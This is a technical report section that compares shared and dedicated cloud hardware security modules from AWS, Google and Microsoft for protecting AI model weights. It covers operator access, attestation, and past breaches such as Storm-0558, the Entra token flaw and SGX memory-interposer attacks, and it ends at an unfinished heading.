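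Most of the difficulty was in showing that an attacker cannot add a fake HSM to a domain. The argument is by induction. Suppose that every member of the domain is genuine, and that any group of operators large enough to approve a change includes at least one honest person. An HSM accepts a new member only if such a group has signed for it. The honest person in the group signs only for genuine machines and people, so the new member must be genuine too. The same reasoning applies to every later change, so a domain that meets both conditions at the start continues to meet them.

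This depends on the assumption about honest operators. If a domain requires two signatures, two dishonest employees acting together can defeat it. The proof also assumes that the first list of members was sound, that genuine HSMs behave as specified, and that the underlying ciphers, signatures and hashes are secure. The proof covers only the protocol, so it does not show whether Amazon's staff procedures justify the assumption about operators.

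The proof covers the design of the protocol but not the software that runs it. In 2019 that software was about 16,500 lines of Java, excluding the cryptographic libraries. AWS checked that it matched the design with ordinary tests and an automated analysis that ran whenever the code changed. The analysis confirmed that no command could return a domain key without first encrypting it under another key. Returning an unencrypted domain key would be disastrous, so this check is valuable, but a program could pass it and still depart from the protocol in other ways.

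The formal model also assumes that hosts are honest, though the authors argue informally that the result extends to corrupt ones. It does not cover key deletion or the secure channel between hosts and HSMs, and the authors left the channel to future work.

The service in the model can create a domain key and use it to encrypt and decrypt. AWS KMS uses those functions to protect customers' keys, but the model does not include customers' accounts, their policies or the software that evaluates their requests. This is the model's most important omission for the question of whether one customer can use another's key. If a front-end host mistakenly let that happen, the theorem would still hold, because no domain key would have leaked. The proof is good evidence that stealing the key database would be useless without the domain keys, and that an outsider cannot obtain those by joining the domain,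 but it has almost no bearing on errors in the permission check.

AWS KMS has also changed since 2019. It runs on newer HSMs, and the domain token now carries signing keys, absent from the published model, for copying customers' keys between regions. According to the 2019 paper, a domain can safely hold additional secrets if they appear only in encrypted form, so the proof may well extend to the newer design, but the published theorem does not cover the code running today.

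### What would have to fail?

To steal a developer's weights through a shared key service, another customer needs the encrypted files and the wrapped data key, and must get the service to unwrap that key once. The files and the wrapped key are in the developer's storage, behind separate permissions, so a flaw in the key service alone would not be enough.

Storage and the key service are less separate than they look, though. AWS KMS uses the same system of credentials and policies as Amazon's other services, according to AWS, and Google's key service relies on the company's general access management. A serious flaw in either company's system could give an attacker access to both the storage and the wrapping key. A developer that connects directly to AWS CloudHSM avoids this risk, because its software logs in to the HSM with separate credentials. The risk remains with a CloudHSM key store or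 a single-tenant Google instance, because the shared software still controls who may use the key.

An error in the authorization software seems the most plausible way for one customer to use another's key. This software handles every customer's requests, has to support sharing between accounts, and must combine several kinds of rule correctly. An attacker who found an error in it would not need to break any cryptography. An accidental mix-up of keys would probably do less harm, because a cipher such as AES in Galois/Counter Mode detects an attempt to decrypt with the wrong key and returns nothing.

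Moving authorization into a dedicated service does not necessarily make it safer. Google Cloud argues that its access management is less prone to bugs and misconfiguration than a custom HSM system. Google has an interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit because Amazon's and Google's software gets constant use and heavy scrutiny, while a developer's own unwrapping service might be the work of a few engineers. The advantage of the developer's service is that strangers cannot send it requests, provided the developer has set up its network properly.

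An attacker could take over a front-end host instead of deceiving it. In AWS KMS, the attacker could then send commands to any HSM in the domain until the session ended, and would see the unencrypted data keys of customers whose requests passed through the host. Customers can keep their data keys hidden from the attacker by having AWS encrypt the reply for their own enclave, but this alone would not stop a compromised host from sending its own commands.

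Extracting the top-level key would do the widest damage. All the HSMs in an AWS domain or a Google region hold it, so an attacker would need to break into only one of them. They would also need the stored customer keys and, at Google, the Cloud KMS master key. A dedicated HSM protects against this more clearly than against anything else on the list, because a customer with its own top-level key loses nothing if someone extracts the shared one.

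The benefit is less clear for flaws in HSM firmware. In a shared service, another customer can reach the firmware only through the few commands that the front-end software passes on. Google Cloud considers this narrow interface a security advantage. CloudHSM customers use standard interfaces such as PKCS #11, which offer many more commands. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier research that found several security problems in commercial PKCS #11 devices. If CloudHSM instances are partitions on shared cards, as seems likely, a hostile neighbor there may have more ways to probe the firmware than a hostile customer of AWS KMS. The same firmware enforces the partition boundary that protects the developer's keys from that neighbor. Azure Managed HSM reduces this risk by placing an enclave between each customer and the card.

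Customers of a shared service also compete for capacity. Amazon and Google both limit how many requests each customer can make, partly so that one customer cannot overload the service for the others. If those limits failed, a developer might temporarily be unable to load its model, but nobody would gain access to its key.

The table compares what customers share in the main arrangements.

| Component | AWS KMS and Google multi-tenant | Google single-tenant | AWS CloudHSM, connected directly | Azure Managed HSM |
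|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization software | Shared | Shared | The developer's own | Microsoft's code, in the customer's own enclaves |
| Top-level key in the HSM | Shared | The customer's own | The customer's own | The customer's own |
| HSM firmware | Shared, with no partition per customer | Shared, with separate partitions | Probably shared, with separate partitions | Shared, with separate partitions |
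| Capacity | Shared, with quotas | Own partitions behind a shared front end | Own instances | Own partitions and enclaves |

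## Who administers the hardware, and can the operator reach the keys?

Someone at the provider has to update an HSM's firmware, replace the device when it fails and keep copies of its keys so that they survive the failure. These jobs require privileged access whether the HSM is dedicated or shared. A developer needs to know whether that access also lets the provider's staff reach the developer's wrapping key.

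An operator could extract the wrapping key in readable form, or leave it in the HSM and use it there to unwrap a data key. A thief who wants the weights doesn't need to extract the wrapping key, because one unwrap per checkpoint is enough. Every HSM in these products strongly protects against extraction, but the products differ widely in what stops the operator from using a key.

The table shows who does the main administrative jobs in five of the products.

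| Product | Firmware | Partitions or HSM membership | Backups | Users | Destruction of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS, which also designs the HSM | Several AWS operators together | AWS stores encrypted copies of customers' keys | AWS operators for the HSMs; the customer for its own keys | The customer schedules deletion |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | Google installs it; the manufacturer signs it | Several Google engineers together | Google stores encrypted copies of customers' keys | The customer, through Google's access management | The customer, with a 30-day delay by default |
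| AWS CloudHSM | AWS installs it; a third party maintains it | AWS, at the customer's request | AWS, daily, in encrypted form | The customer's administrators | The customer; AWS can also erase an HSM |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | As for multi-tenant | Google, at the customer's request | Setup creates them | The customer, with a quorum for its administrators' keys | The customer, with a quorum for the whole instance |
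| Azure Managed HSM | Microsoft installs it | Microsoft's control software | Microsoft's software, in a form its staff cannot read | The customer, through Microsoft's identity service | Microsoft's software can delete a partition |

With Bare Metal HSM, the customer does nearly all of this. According to Google Cloud, the customer configures the devices and gets support from the manufacturer, while Google provides physical and network security. A developer considering Azure Cloud HSM or Azure Key Vault Premium should ask Microsoft who does each job in the table, especially who controls the master partition on the Marvell cards.

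### Amazon's operators

According to AWS, each employee who administers AWS KMS has a hardware token with a private key for signing commands. To change a domain, one of them signs the command and passes it to colleagues, who add their signatures. AWS says an HSM then verifies the signatures against the public keys in its domain state and checks that the signers together satisfy the rule for that command.

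The commands that go through this process can add or remove HSMs, operators and front-end hosts, replace the domain keys, and change the signature rules. A new HSM has no list of operators to check against, so AWS explains that an operator sets up the first domain in a region by hand, using a command that requires no authentication. The security of every later change therefore depends on how carefully Amazon supervised that setup.

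Amazon both designs and runs these HSMs, so no outside manufacturer has to approve new firmware. The design partly makes up for the lack of outside approval. According to AWS, an HSM can't load firmware while in service and loses all its keys when switched off. An HSM with altered firmware would therefore start without any domain keys and receive them only after a quorum of operators admitted it. Almeida and colleagues point out that losing the keys at power-off also simplifies physical protection, since Amazon only has to make sure that nobody can attack a machine without cutting its power. The HSM checks its firmware at startup with an error-detection code, which catches corruption well but is much weaker against someone who alters both the firmware and the code.

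Unwrapping a data key requires only a front-end host's session with an HSM, not a quorum. AWS's security policy for the HSM also lists the administrator role, which employees hold, among the roles that can run the decryption command. The rules AWS sets for each domain determine whether an employee can run it in practice, and AWS illustrates those rules only with an invented example. AWS may well restrict decryption to hosts, since its account of sessions mentions only hosts using customers' keys. Any such restriction would come from AWS's configuration, not from the certified hardware.

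Amazon's staff could also make an HSM use a key without tampering with its protections. A dishonest quorum of operators could add a rogue front-end host to the domain. Engineers who maintain the front-end software would not need any operator's signature to change how it checks permissions. Amazon presumably reviews such changes closely, but an HSM would accept commands from the altered host.

### Google's engineers

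Google divides the administration of its multi-tenant HSMs in a similar way. Several of the engineers who run the service must verify an HSM's configuration before Google installs it in a data center, and changing it later also requires several of them. On-site technicians maintain the machines but can't access an HSM's configuration, running software or storage. Google Cloud also says the servers hosting the HSMs can't run unauthorized processes.

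Google's HSMs accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, Marvell. To install malicious firmware, an attacker would therefore need help from both Marvell and Google, or a flaw in the signature check. If someone discovers a serious flaw in the firmware, Google can switch off the affected functions until Marvell supplies a fix. AWS KMS does not divide control over firmware between two companies.

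These controls cover the HSM but not the Cloud KMS servers in front of it. Google says that its system operators cannot access, use or extract customers' keys in the course of their duties. Whether that holds for the engineers who write and release the Cloud KMS software depends on how Google controls changes to the code.

### What AWS keeps in CloudHSM

A CloudHSM customer creates the accounts that can use its keys. A new cluster has a default administrator account, and the customer sets its password when activating the cluster, according to AWS's *HSM user management with CloudHSM CLI*. The accounts that customers create now have one of two roles. Admins manage users, and crypto users create and use keys. Older guides call the admins "crypto officers". Crypto officers can only manage users, according to *amazon cloudhsm security dubt*, a discussion on AWS's support forum.

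These accounts exist only on the HSMs. AWS stresses that they are separate from ordinary cloud identities, so someone who steals a powerful credential for the developer's AWS account can't log in to the HSM and unwrap a data key. The thief could delete the HSMs through AWS's management interface, which would stop the developer from loading its models but would not expose the weights.

An admin can't use the wrapping key directly, but can change a crypto user's password and then log in as that user. The customer can stop an admin from doing this alone by requiring quorum approval to create users, delete them or change their passwords. AWS also requires at least the current quorum of admins to approve any change to the quorum size, so one admin can't lower it first.

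Customers can also require a quorum for certain operations on an individual key. AWS lists wrapping and unwrapping other keys, sharing the key, changing its attributes and signing with it. Unwrapping here means loading the unwrapped key into the HSM, not returning it to a server. The list doesn't include ordinary decryption, which a server would normally use to recover a data key. These quorums therefore do more to stop someone from copying or sharing the wrapping key than to stop a compromised server from using it.

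AWS has its own account on each HSM, called the appliance user, which it uses to monitor the HSM's health, take encrypted backups and publish audit logs to the customer's account. Packt's *Appliance User*, part of an exam guide, adds that this account synchronizes the HSMs in a cluster and can erase them, but can't add users or change anyone else's password. AWS therefore has no login for unwrapping a data key.

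The backups contain the cluster's users and policies as well as its keys. The HSM encrypts each backup before it leaves the device, and AWS says it has no access to the key that decrypts it. According to an answer in *usage of private key after cluster initialization*, also on AWS's forum, a backup can be restored only to authentic HSMs in the customer's AWS account, and the customer doesn't have to supply its private key. An operator who restored a backup without permission would get another HSM with the same users but would still need one of their passwords. The customer holds no secret that could prevent the restoration, so it has to rely on the HSMs to reject counterfeit hardware and to enforce the same logins after a restore.

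AWS also installs CloudHSM's firmware. A third party maintains it, and AWS says the HSM accepts only firmware signed with a key that AWS doesn't have. As in Google's service, a malicious update would need a second company's cooperation.

The weakest part of this arrangement may be the client software, which AWS supplies and which runs on the developer's server. AWS says it can't read the traffic between that server and the HSM, because the client encrypts it from end to end. But the client also handles the HSM password, and an altered version could capture the password and give the attacker the same access to the wrapping key as the server has. A developer that chose CloudHSM to keep AWS out should review new versions of the client before installing them.

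### Google's control keys

In Google's single-tenant product, the customer's administrators control the instance with private keys that they create outside Google Cloud, and Google receives only the public keys. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* requires at least three administrators and a quorum of at least two. The quorum must be smaller than the number of administrators, so that the others can still act if one person loses a key. All the administrators must sign when they first set up the instance, and they can't change the quorum size afterwards.

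Later changes to the instance have three steps, which Google Cloud describes as follows:

1. An administrator proposes an operation, such as replacing a colleague's control key. The proposal records the state of the system and expires after 24 hours.
2. Enough administrators to form a quorum sign challenges with their control keys, and one of them uploads the signatures.
3. Someone with permission to execute proposals carries out the operation before the proposal expires.

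Google Cloud recommends dividing the permissions for these steps between at least two people. It also advises keeping control keys on physical tokens, with at least one spare.

A quorum can disable the instance, which withdraws Google's access to the partitions. Every key in the instance then stops working until a quorum enables the instance again. A quorum must also refresh the instance at least every 730 days, or it is disabled automatically. Google can't restore access for customers who have lost too many control keys to form a quorum. A developer in that position would eventually lose any model whose only copy was encrypted under a key in the instance.

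One employee with the right permissions can create a wrapping key without a quorum, and unwrapping a data key with it doesn't require a quorum either.

The quorum also doesn't cover every destructive or sensitive act. Deleting the cloud project that contains the instance makes its keys unrecoverable, so Google Cloud recommends placing a lien (a lock that prevents deletion) on the project. A single administrator can also propose and sign the promotion of a customer-imported AES key to a "trusted" key, which can then encrypt other keys for export. Anyone who kept a readable copy of the imported key could decrypt the exported keys outside any HSM.

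This works only on keys that the customer marked as exportable at creation, and nobody can change that setting later. A developer that doesn't need to move its wrapping key to another cloud should make it non-exportable, so that a single dishonest administrator couldn't take it out this way, even with permission to import and export keys.

### Microsoft's enclaves

In Azure Managed HSM, neither Microsoft's staff nor the customer has the login for the customer's partitions. Only the software in the customer's enclaves has it. The enclaves use Intel SGX, a processor feature that can also produce a signed report of the code an enclave runs. Microsoft Azure describes how its software sets up a pool of three partitions without showing anyone their credentials:

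1. Microsoft's control software starts an enclave for the customer on each of the pool's three servers.
2. Each enclave connects to a partition on its server's card, erases it and sets a random username and password.
3. One enclave, the primary, creates a certificate that marks the customer's ownership of the pool, using a private key generated in the HSM. It also generates a key to encrypt the service's stored data.
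4. The other two enclaves contact the primary over attested TLS, a form of TLS in which each side proves that it is a genuine enclave running code signed with the service's own signing key. The primary sends them the ownership certificate with its private key and the data encryption key, and they certify their own partitions.
5. The three HSMs share a further key for protecting the messages between them. They encrypt the exchange so that even the enclaves, which carry the messages, can't read it.
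6. Each enclave creates a key for its TLS connections with the customer and gets a certificate from Microsoft's public certificate system.
7. The enclaves encrypt their secrets and write them to disk. To do this they use keys that each processor derives from its own hardware secret and the key that signed the enclave's code, so only code with the same signer can decrypt them, and only on the same processor.

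Microsoft's software can create, delete and resize partitions. It can also take "blind" backups, encrypted under a key that the customer provides. It can restore these backups only inside a Managed HSM instance that belongs to the same customer.

Before the pool goes into service, the customer must download its security domain, an encrypted file with everything needed to rebuild the pool after the loss of a whole region. The file contains the pool's ownership key, the partition credentials, the key that the HSMs share and an initial backup. The enclaves encrypt it under a new symmetric key and split that key into shares with Shamir's Secret Sharing. Anyone with at least a chosen number of shares can reconstruct the key, while fewer shares reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of three out of five, for example, the customer provides five RSA public keys and needs any three of the matching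 private keys to open the file.

Microsoft can't open the security domain because it doesn't have those private keys. The customer has to protect the private keys at least as carefully as the weights, because someone with the security domain file and enough of the private keys could rebuild the pool under their own control. Keeping the private keys offline, with different people, makes that much harder.

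This quorum applies only to recovery. In everyday use, the enclaves authenticate people and servers through Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The pool's first administrators, whom the customer names, and the Global Administrators of the customer's Entra account can all set the pool's access policies. Many companies give the Global Administrator role to general IT staff. An attacker who took over one of these administrators' accounts could grant themselves use of the wrapping key without breaking into an enclave. CloudHSM's separate logins protect against this attack, but the developer has to manage them.

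### What can a customer verify?

Google's HSMs sign an attestation statement whenever a customer creates or imports a key, in both the shared and the dedicated service. The statement and its certificates let the customer verify that the hardware and firmware are genuine, that the HSM is in FIPS mode, that Google manages the HSM and the partition, and that the key can't be extracted. They also show that the HSM generated the key for that entry in the customer's account. For an imported symmetric key, the statement shows that the key in the HSM matches the one the customer sent.

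The HSM's signed statement is strong evidence against a fake HSM or a key that exists only in software. But the HSM signs it when creating or importing the key, so the statement doesn't show which firmware the HSM will run a year later.

CloudHSM customers can check their HSM's certificates to confirm that the HSM is authentic and is the model NIST validated. The HSMs behind AWS KMS also have an attestation command, but only AWS's own hosts and staff can run it. AWS KMS customers therefore have to rely on Amazon and its auditors for assurance that a genuine HSM holds their wrapping key.

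Unlike the others, Azure Managed HSM has attestation that covers service code as well as hardware. Each enclave's report identifies its code by a hash, a short fingerprint of the program, and by the key that signed the code. According to Microsoft, the enclaves use these reports to check one another. To rely on the reports directly, a developer would need to see them and know what the code does, since a hash alone shows that the code is the version Microsoft released but not that this version is safe. The developer should therefore ask Microsoft whether it can get the reports and inspect the source code.

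For everything else, the customer relies on the provider's conduct and on audits of it. Microsoft says independent auditors regularly verify its physical controls, which include locked racks, against standards such as FedRAMP High, a US government program for cloud services. AWS says the same of its KMS HSMs under many compliance programs. For CloudHSM, AWS says the hardware's FIPS validation often satisfies compliance requirements without a separate audit program. Audits can uncover careless procedures and discourage employees from breaking the rules, but they are weak evidence that a few authorized people haven't secretly changed something after the auditors left.

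### Do the providers' claims hold up?

AWS, Google and Microsoft disagree about what a customer gains from dedicated hardware. AWS says that its custom key stores are no more secure than the standard one. Microsoft promises Managed HSM customers "full and exclusive control over who can access keys". Google offers customers cryptographic isolation from other customers and the power to revoke Google's access.

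AWS's claim is nearly right for a CloudHSM key store, because a malicious change to the AWS KMS software could unwrap data keys there as well as in the standard service. The customer has the advantage of being able to lock AWS KMS out of the cluster, but this helps only once the customer suspects a problem. A customer of the standard service can get a similar advantage by importing its own key material and keeping a copy elsewhere. It can then delete the material from AWS KMS immediately, but it must trust AWS's software to carry out the deletion.

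The claim doesn't extend to a developer that connects to CloudHSM directly. In that case, no AWS service controls who may use the wrapping key, and AWS's own account on the HSM can't unwrap anything. This protects the key from Amazon's staff better than AWS KMS does. It removes one group of people who could misuse the key by changing Amazon's software, as long as the developer protects its HSM passwords and the servers that store them.

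Google's isolation claim concerns other customers, and it is only as reliable as the partition firmware. The isolation doesn't restrict Google, as Google Cloud effectively acknowledges by calling the product "jointly managed". Revocation does restrict Google, but only while the instance is disabled, when the developer can't use its keys either. Revocation is also stronger if the HSM partition itself verifies the control-key signatures, because Google then can't enable a disabled instance by changing its own software. Google's description of control keys as a second login factor suggests that the partition does verify them, but a developer paying for revocation should confirm this.

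Microsoft's claim has the most engineering behind it, but "exclusive" is too strong. The customer decides who has access, and Microsoft's administrators have no login that lets them override that decision. However, the enclaves accept one another because their code has the same signature, the processors release stored secrets on the same basis, and the Managed HSM team controls the key that signs the code. If the team signed a malicious version of the service and installed it on the pool's own servers, that version could probably decrypt the partition credentials and use the customer's keys. A lone employee would struggle to do this, because Microsoft restricts the signing key to this team and keeps it in the system that also protects the Windows signing key. The claim also assumes that SGX withstands physical attacks, which researchers have given good reason to doubt.

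A legal order is harder to defend against than a dishonest employee because it can direct the whole company to cooperate. If a government demanded a wrapping key, all three providers could truthfully answer that they cannot extract it. AWS says there is no mechanism for anyone to view or export a readable key, even during disaster recovery. An order for stored data would produce only encrypted keys and backups.

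An order could instead demand that the provider make its service unwrap one particular data key. Whether a government can force a company to write or sign new software for this purpose depends on the country and is often disputed. If it can, the technical obstacles differ from product to product:

- In AWS KMS and Google's multi-tenant service, the provider would have to change the permission check in its own software. It would not need anyone else's cooperation.
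- In Google's single-tenant service the same change would probably work while the instance is enabled. The developer could disable the instance if it learned of the order, but a secrecy requirement would take away that warning.
- Microsoft would have to sign altered enclave code or, perhaps more easily, have Entra issue a false identity with permission to use the key.
- With a direct connection to CloudHSM, Amazon would have to capture a password from the developer's server, alter the client software, or persuade a second company to sign malicious firmware.

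Direct use of CloudHSM therefore makes it hardest, among the services that the providers run, for an operator under government order to reach the keys. Bare Metal HSM may make it harder still, since Google has no administrative login to the customer's devices. Neither protects weights that the developer decrypts on an ordinary server in the same provider's cloud, because the government could order the provider to copy the server's memory without touching the HSM.

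## What have past breaches shown about how keys are lost?

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Investigators link the group, known as Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. The breach is the best-documented theft of a major cloud provider's key, and nine months later Microsoft still could not explain how the group had obtained it. The other cases here are flaws that researchers found and reported, and none involved a thief extracting a customer's wrapping key from a cloud HSM.

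### The Microsoft signing key

The stolen key was a signing key, which has a different purpose from a wrapping key. When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a signed token, a short statement of who the person is. Other services accept any token with a valid signature. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, Microsoft created this key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. A separate flaw made Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, accept tokens signed with it too. Storm-0558 could therefore forge a token for essentially any Exchange Online account. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

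Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alert to warn staff about old keys still in use. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using a custom alert on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license. Microsoft invalidated the key eight days after the department contacted it.

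Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Staff could have moved the dump from the isolated signing system to a debugging environment, which Storm-0558 could have reached through an engineer's account it had compromised in 2021. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct its account until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis remained that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment.

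If that is right, either a shared key service or a dedicated HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because a key that exists in readable form only inside an HSM can't appear in a server's crash dump. Neither would have helped if the attackers had taken over the signing service, because they could then have used the HSM to sign their tokens. Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, but it lacked the logs to determine how or when the key was stolen.

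The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers store their own identity keys in isolated systems, using "technologies such as dedicated HSMs" where feasible. It did not compare the shared and dedicated services that customers can buy, or endorse one over the other. It also accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales. The Board wanted isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible, and AWS KMS also fits that description for wrapping keys.

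Another of its recommendations does favor dedicated HSMs. The Board advised providers to tie keys to individual customers, so that a thief gains less from each one. One Microsoft key signed tokens for all consumers and, because of the flaw, also gave access to business customers' accounts. Amazon and Google share top-level keys among customers, contrary to the Board's advice, although a thief would also need the database of customers' encrypted keys.

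Microsoft has since moved its signing keys for Entra and consumer accounts into its own dedicated product, Azure Managed HSM, where it now generates, stores and automatically rotates them, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor shields from the host, and was moving Entra's. Microsoft later said it had moved about 95% of Entra's signing machines. Charlie Bell, then head of security at Microsoft, said each of these improvements "helps mitigate the attack vectors that we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

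Microsoft says moving the signing machines improves key protection, which suggests that readable signing keys may still enter those machines' memory. If so, Microsoft has the same problem as a developer whose data key leaves the HSM for a server, and it has responded by protecting the server as well.

A developer would find it harder to recover from the theft of its weights than Microsoft did from the theft of its signing key, because nobody can invalidate a stolen copy of the weights. Once Microsoft invalidated the key, services stopped accepting the forged tokens, and Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back in.

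### The Entra flaw of 2025

Azure Managed HSM uses Entra to identify its callers, and Entra's signing keys are now stored in Managed HSM. A developer that keeps its wrapping key in Managed HSM therefore relies on Microsoft to protect Entra as well as the developer's own partitions. In July 2025 a researcher found a way to impersonate Entra users without stealing any signing key.

Some Microsoft services use undocumented credentials called Actor tokens when they call one another on behalf of a user. The calling service attaches an unsigned statement of which user it represents. *One Token to rule them all* (dirkjanm, 2025) explains that an old interface for managing Entra directories failed to check that the token and the user belonged to the same customer. With a token from a test account, dirkjanm could pose as any user of another customer's directory, including a Global Administrator. An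 attacker would have needed only the victim's directory identifier, which is public, and a user number that was easy to guess.

The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), its entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days after the report and said its internal telemetry showed no abuse. Customers could not fully check this claim, because neither issuing Actor tokens nor reading a directory through the old interface left a record. Changes to a directory usually appeared in the customer's audit log, but under the name of the impersonated administrator.

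The flawed interface managed directories and had no commands for using keys, so an attacker could not have unwrapped a data key through it. But dirkjanm points out that a false Global Administrator could have created a new administrator account and then signed in normally to other services. Microsoft's access rules would have allowed that account to reach a wrapping key in either product:

- In Azure Key Vault, a Global Administrator could first take rights over the customer's Azure subscription, the account that contains its cloud resources. Microsoft lists the subscription's Owner and User Access Administrator among the roles that can assign permissions on a vault. The attacker could therefore have authorized an account of their own to use the wrapping key.
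- In Managed HSM, rights over the subscription are not enough, because Microsoft deliberately separates management of the HSM from access to its keys. A subscription administrator can delete the HSM but can't use a key in it. Global Administrators are an exception. They can assign the Managed HSM Administrator role even if they have no role on the HSM, which Microsoft says is by design, to help with setup and recovery. The new administrator could then have granted use of the wrapping key.

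An attacker could therefore have used the flaw against both products, and might have needed fewer steps for Managed HSM. This is an inference from dirkjanm's account and Microsoft's access rules. dirkjanm tested the flaw only on directories they were authorized to use and did not report trying it against a key. A developer that accepted requests only from its own private network would have added an obstacle. But the attacker could have tried to change those network settings with the same administrator rights, and could have used those rights to reach the encrypted weights in Azure storage.

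Neither the shared service nor the dedicated one would have stopped this attack, because both trusted the same identity system. An HSM with separate logins, such as AWS CloudHSM, would reject a forged cloud identity. The attacker might still use the forged identity to take over a server that holds an HSM password, but that would take more work and give the developer more chances to notice.

Identity systems also differ between providers. AWS told the Cyber Safety Review Board that its customers' software signs each request with a key derived for a narrow purpose, so a captured request can authorize only the action it was made for. Google said it records most credentials in a database when it issues them and later checks that it issued them. Either approach makes it harder for someone with one stolen key to impersonate every customer, although neither rules out a bug in the permission check.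 These differences are a reason to compare how providers authenticate requests before comparing their HSMs.

### Can an attacker break into the HSM itself?

Flaws in HSM firmware can also expose keys. At the Black Hat security conference in 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, showed that an attacker could take full control of one manufacturer's HSM remotely, without logging in, and extract all its secrets, including keys and administrators' credentials. The flaws were in the code that handled PKCS #11 commands. Another flaw in how the HSM checked firmware signatures let the researchers install altered firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates.

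Bédrune and Campana did not name the manufacturer but said banks and large cloud providers used its products. The manufacturer issued fixes after they reported the flaws privately. Their attack shows that an attacker can extract keys from tamper-resistant hardware without physical access to it. It has no direct bearing on the Marvell cards or the AWS KMS hardware in use today, which are different devices.

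A dedicated HSM would not have stopped this attack and could have been easier to compromise. An intruder on any server connected directly to it could try every PKCS #11 command, while a shared service's narrow interface might have kept the intruder from reaching the flawed code. But an attacker who got through a shared service could have endangered every customer in the region, whereas a breach of a dedicated HSM would have affected only the developer using it.

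The failed signature check matters for Google's services and AWS CloudHSM because the outside signature on their firmware protects customers only if the HSM checks it correctly. If a backdoor survives updates, installing the corrected firmware after a break-in may not remove the attacker.

More recently, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only attack on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan, a server chip introduced in 2021. The security processor performs some of the duties of an HSM by guarding the secrets that identify the chip. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on it. Weak access controls on the chip's permanent storage then let them extract the root seed, the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

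With this seed, an attacker can forge attestation reports, including reports that the firmware is up to date. A developer that releases its data key only to servers with a valid report could then be tricked into sending the key to a machine the attacker controls. Neither a shared nor a dedicated HSM would prevent this, because the HSM would be following the developer's rule correctly. The attack does not apply to the Intel enclaves in Managed HSM, but it matters to a developer that uses older AMD machines to protect its weights.

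### Reading an enclave's memory from outside

Three attacks disclosed in 2025 are more directly relevant to Managed HSM, whose Intel SGX enclaves contain the credentials for the customer's partitions. All three require physical access to the server and use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt an enclave's data before writing it to memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, current designs encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. An observer who sees an encrypted value appear twice therefore knows the data was the same both times. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this by causing known values to appear and building a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into data, without learning the encryption key. Battering RAM instead interferes with memory signals so that two addresses lead to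 the same piece of memory, which lets the attacker bypass the processor's access rules.

| Attack | Intel servers affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | About $1,000 or less | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and for Intel's confidential virtual machines |

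The generations in the table come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says also works on AMD servers. For WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a passive device from second-hand electronics (SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes (SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*).

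In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap attack to newer memory. They note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyzer, an instrument that records electrical signals. They also needed control of the server's operating system to move the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could observe. A technician with no other access therefore couldn't carry out the attack, but someone working with a system administrator could.

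The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was still fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed the attestation checks of NVIDIA, which makes most AI accelerators, while running jobs on graphics processors outside any protected environment. In a separate test, they read an application's private key directly from its enclave, so replacing the attestation keys would not solve the whole problem. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

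Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this on current hardware. Intel says these physical attacks are outside the scope of SGX's protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of its own technology. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and so resisted these attacks. Intel gave up that protection on servers to support up to a terabyte of enclave memory instead of 512 megabytes.

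*New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the recommended defense against WireTap is to run servers in a secure building and choose a cloud provider with independent physical security. This helps against intruders but does little for a customer who wants protection from the provider. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that one purpose of an enclave is to hide its computations from the cloud provider. The provider's staff are also the people most likely to be able to open the server. KU Leuven names maintenance workers and government surveillance as possible routes for the Battering RAM attack, and says the attack leaves no trace.

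### Do these attacks reach Managed HSM?

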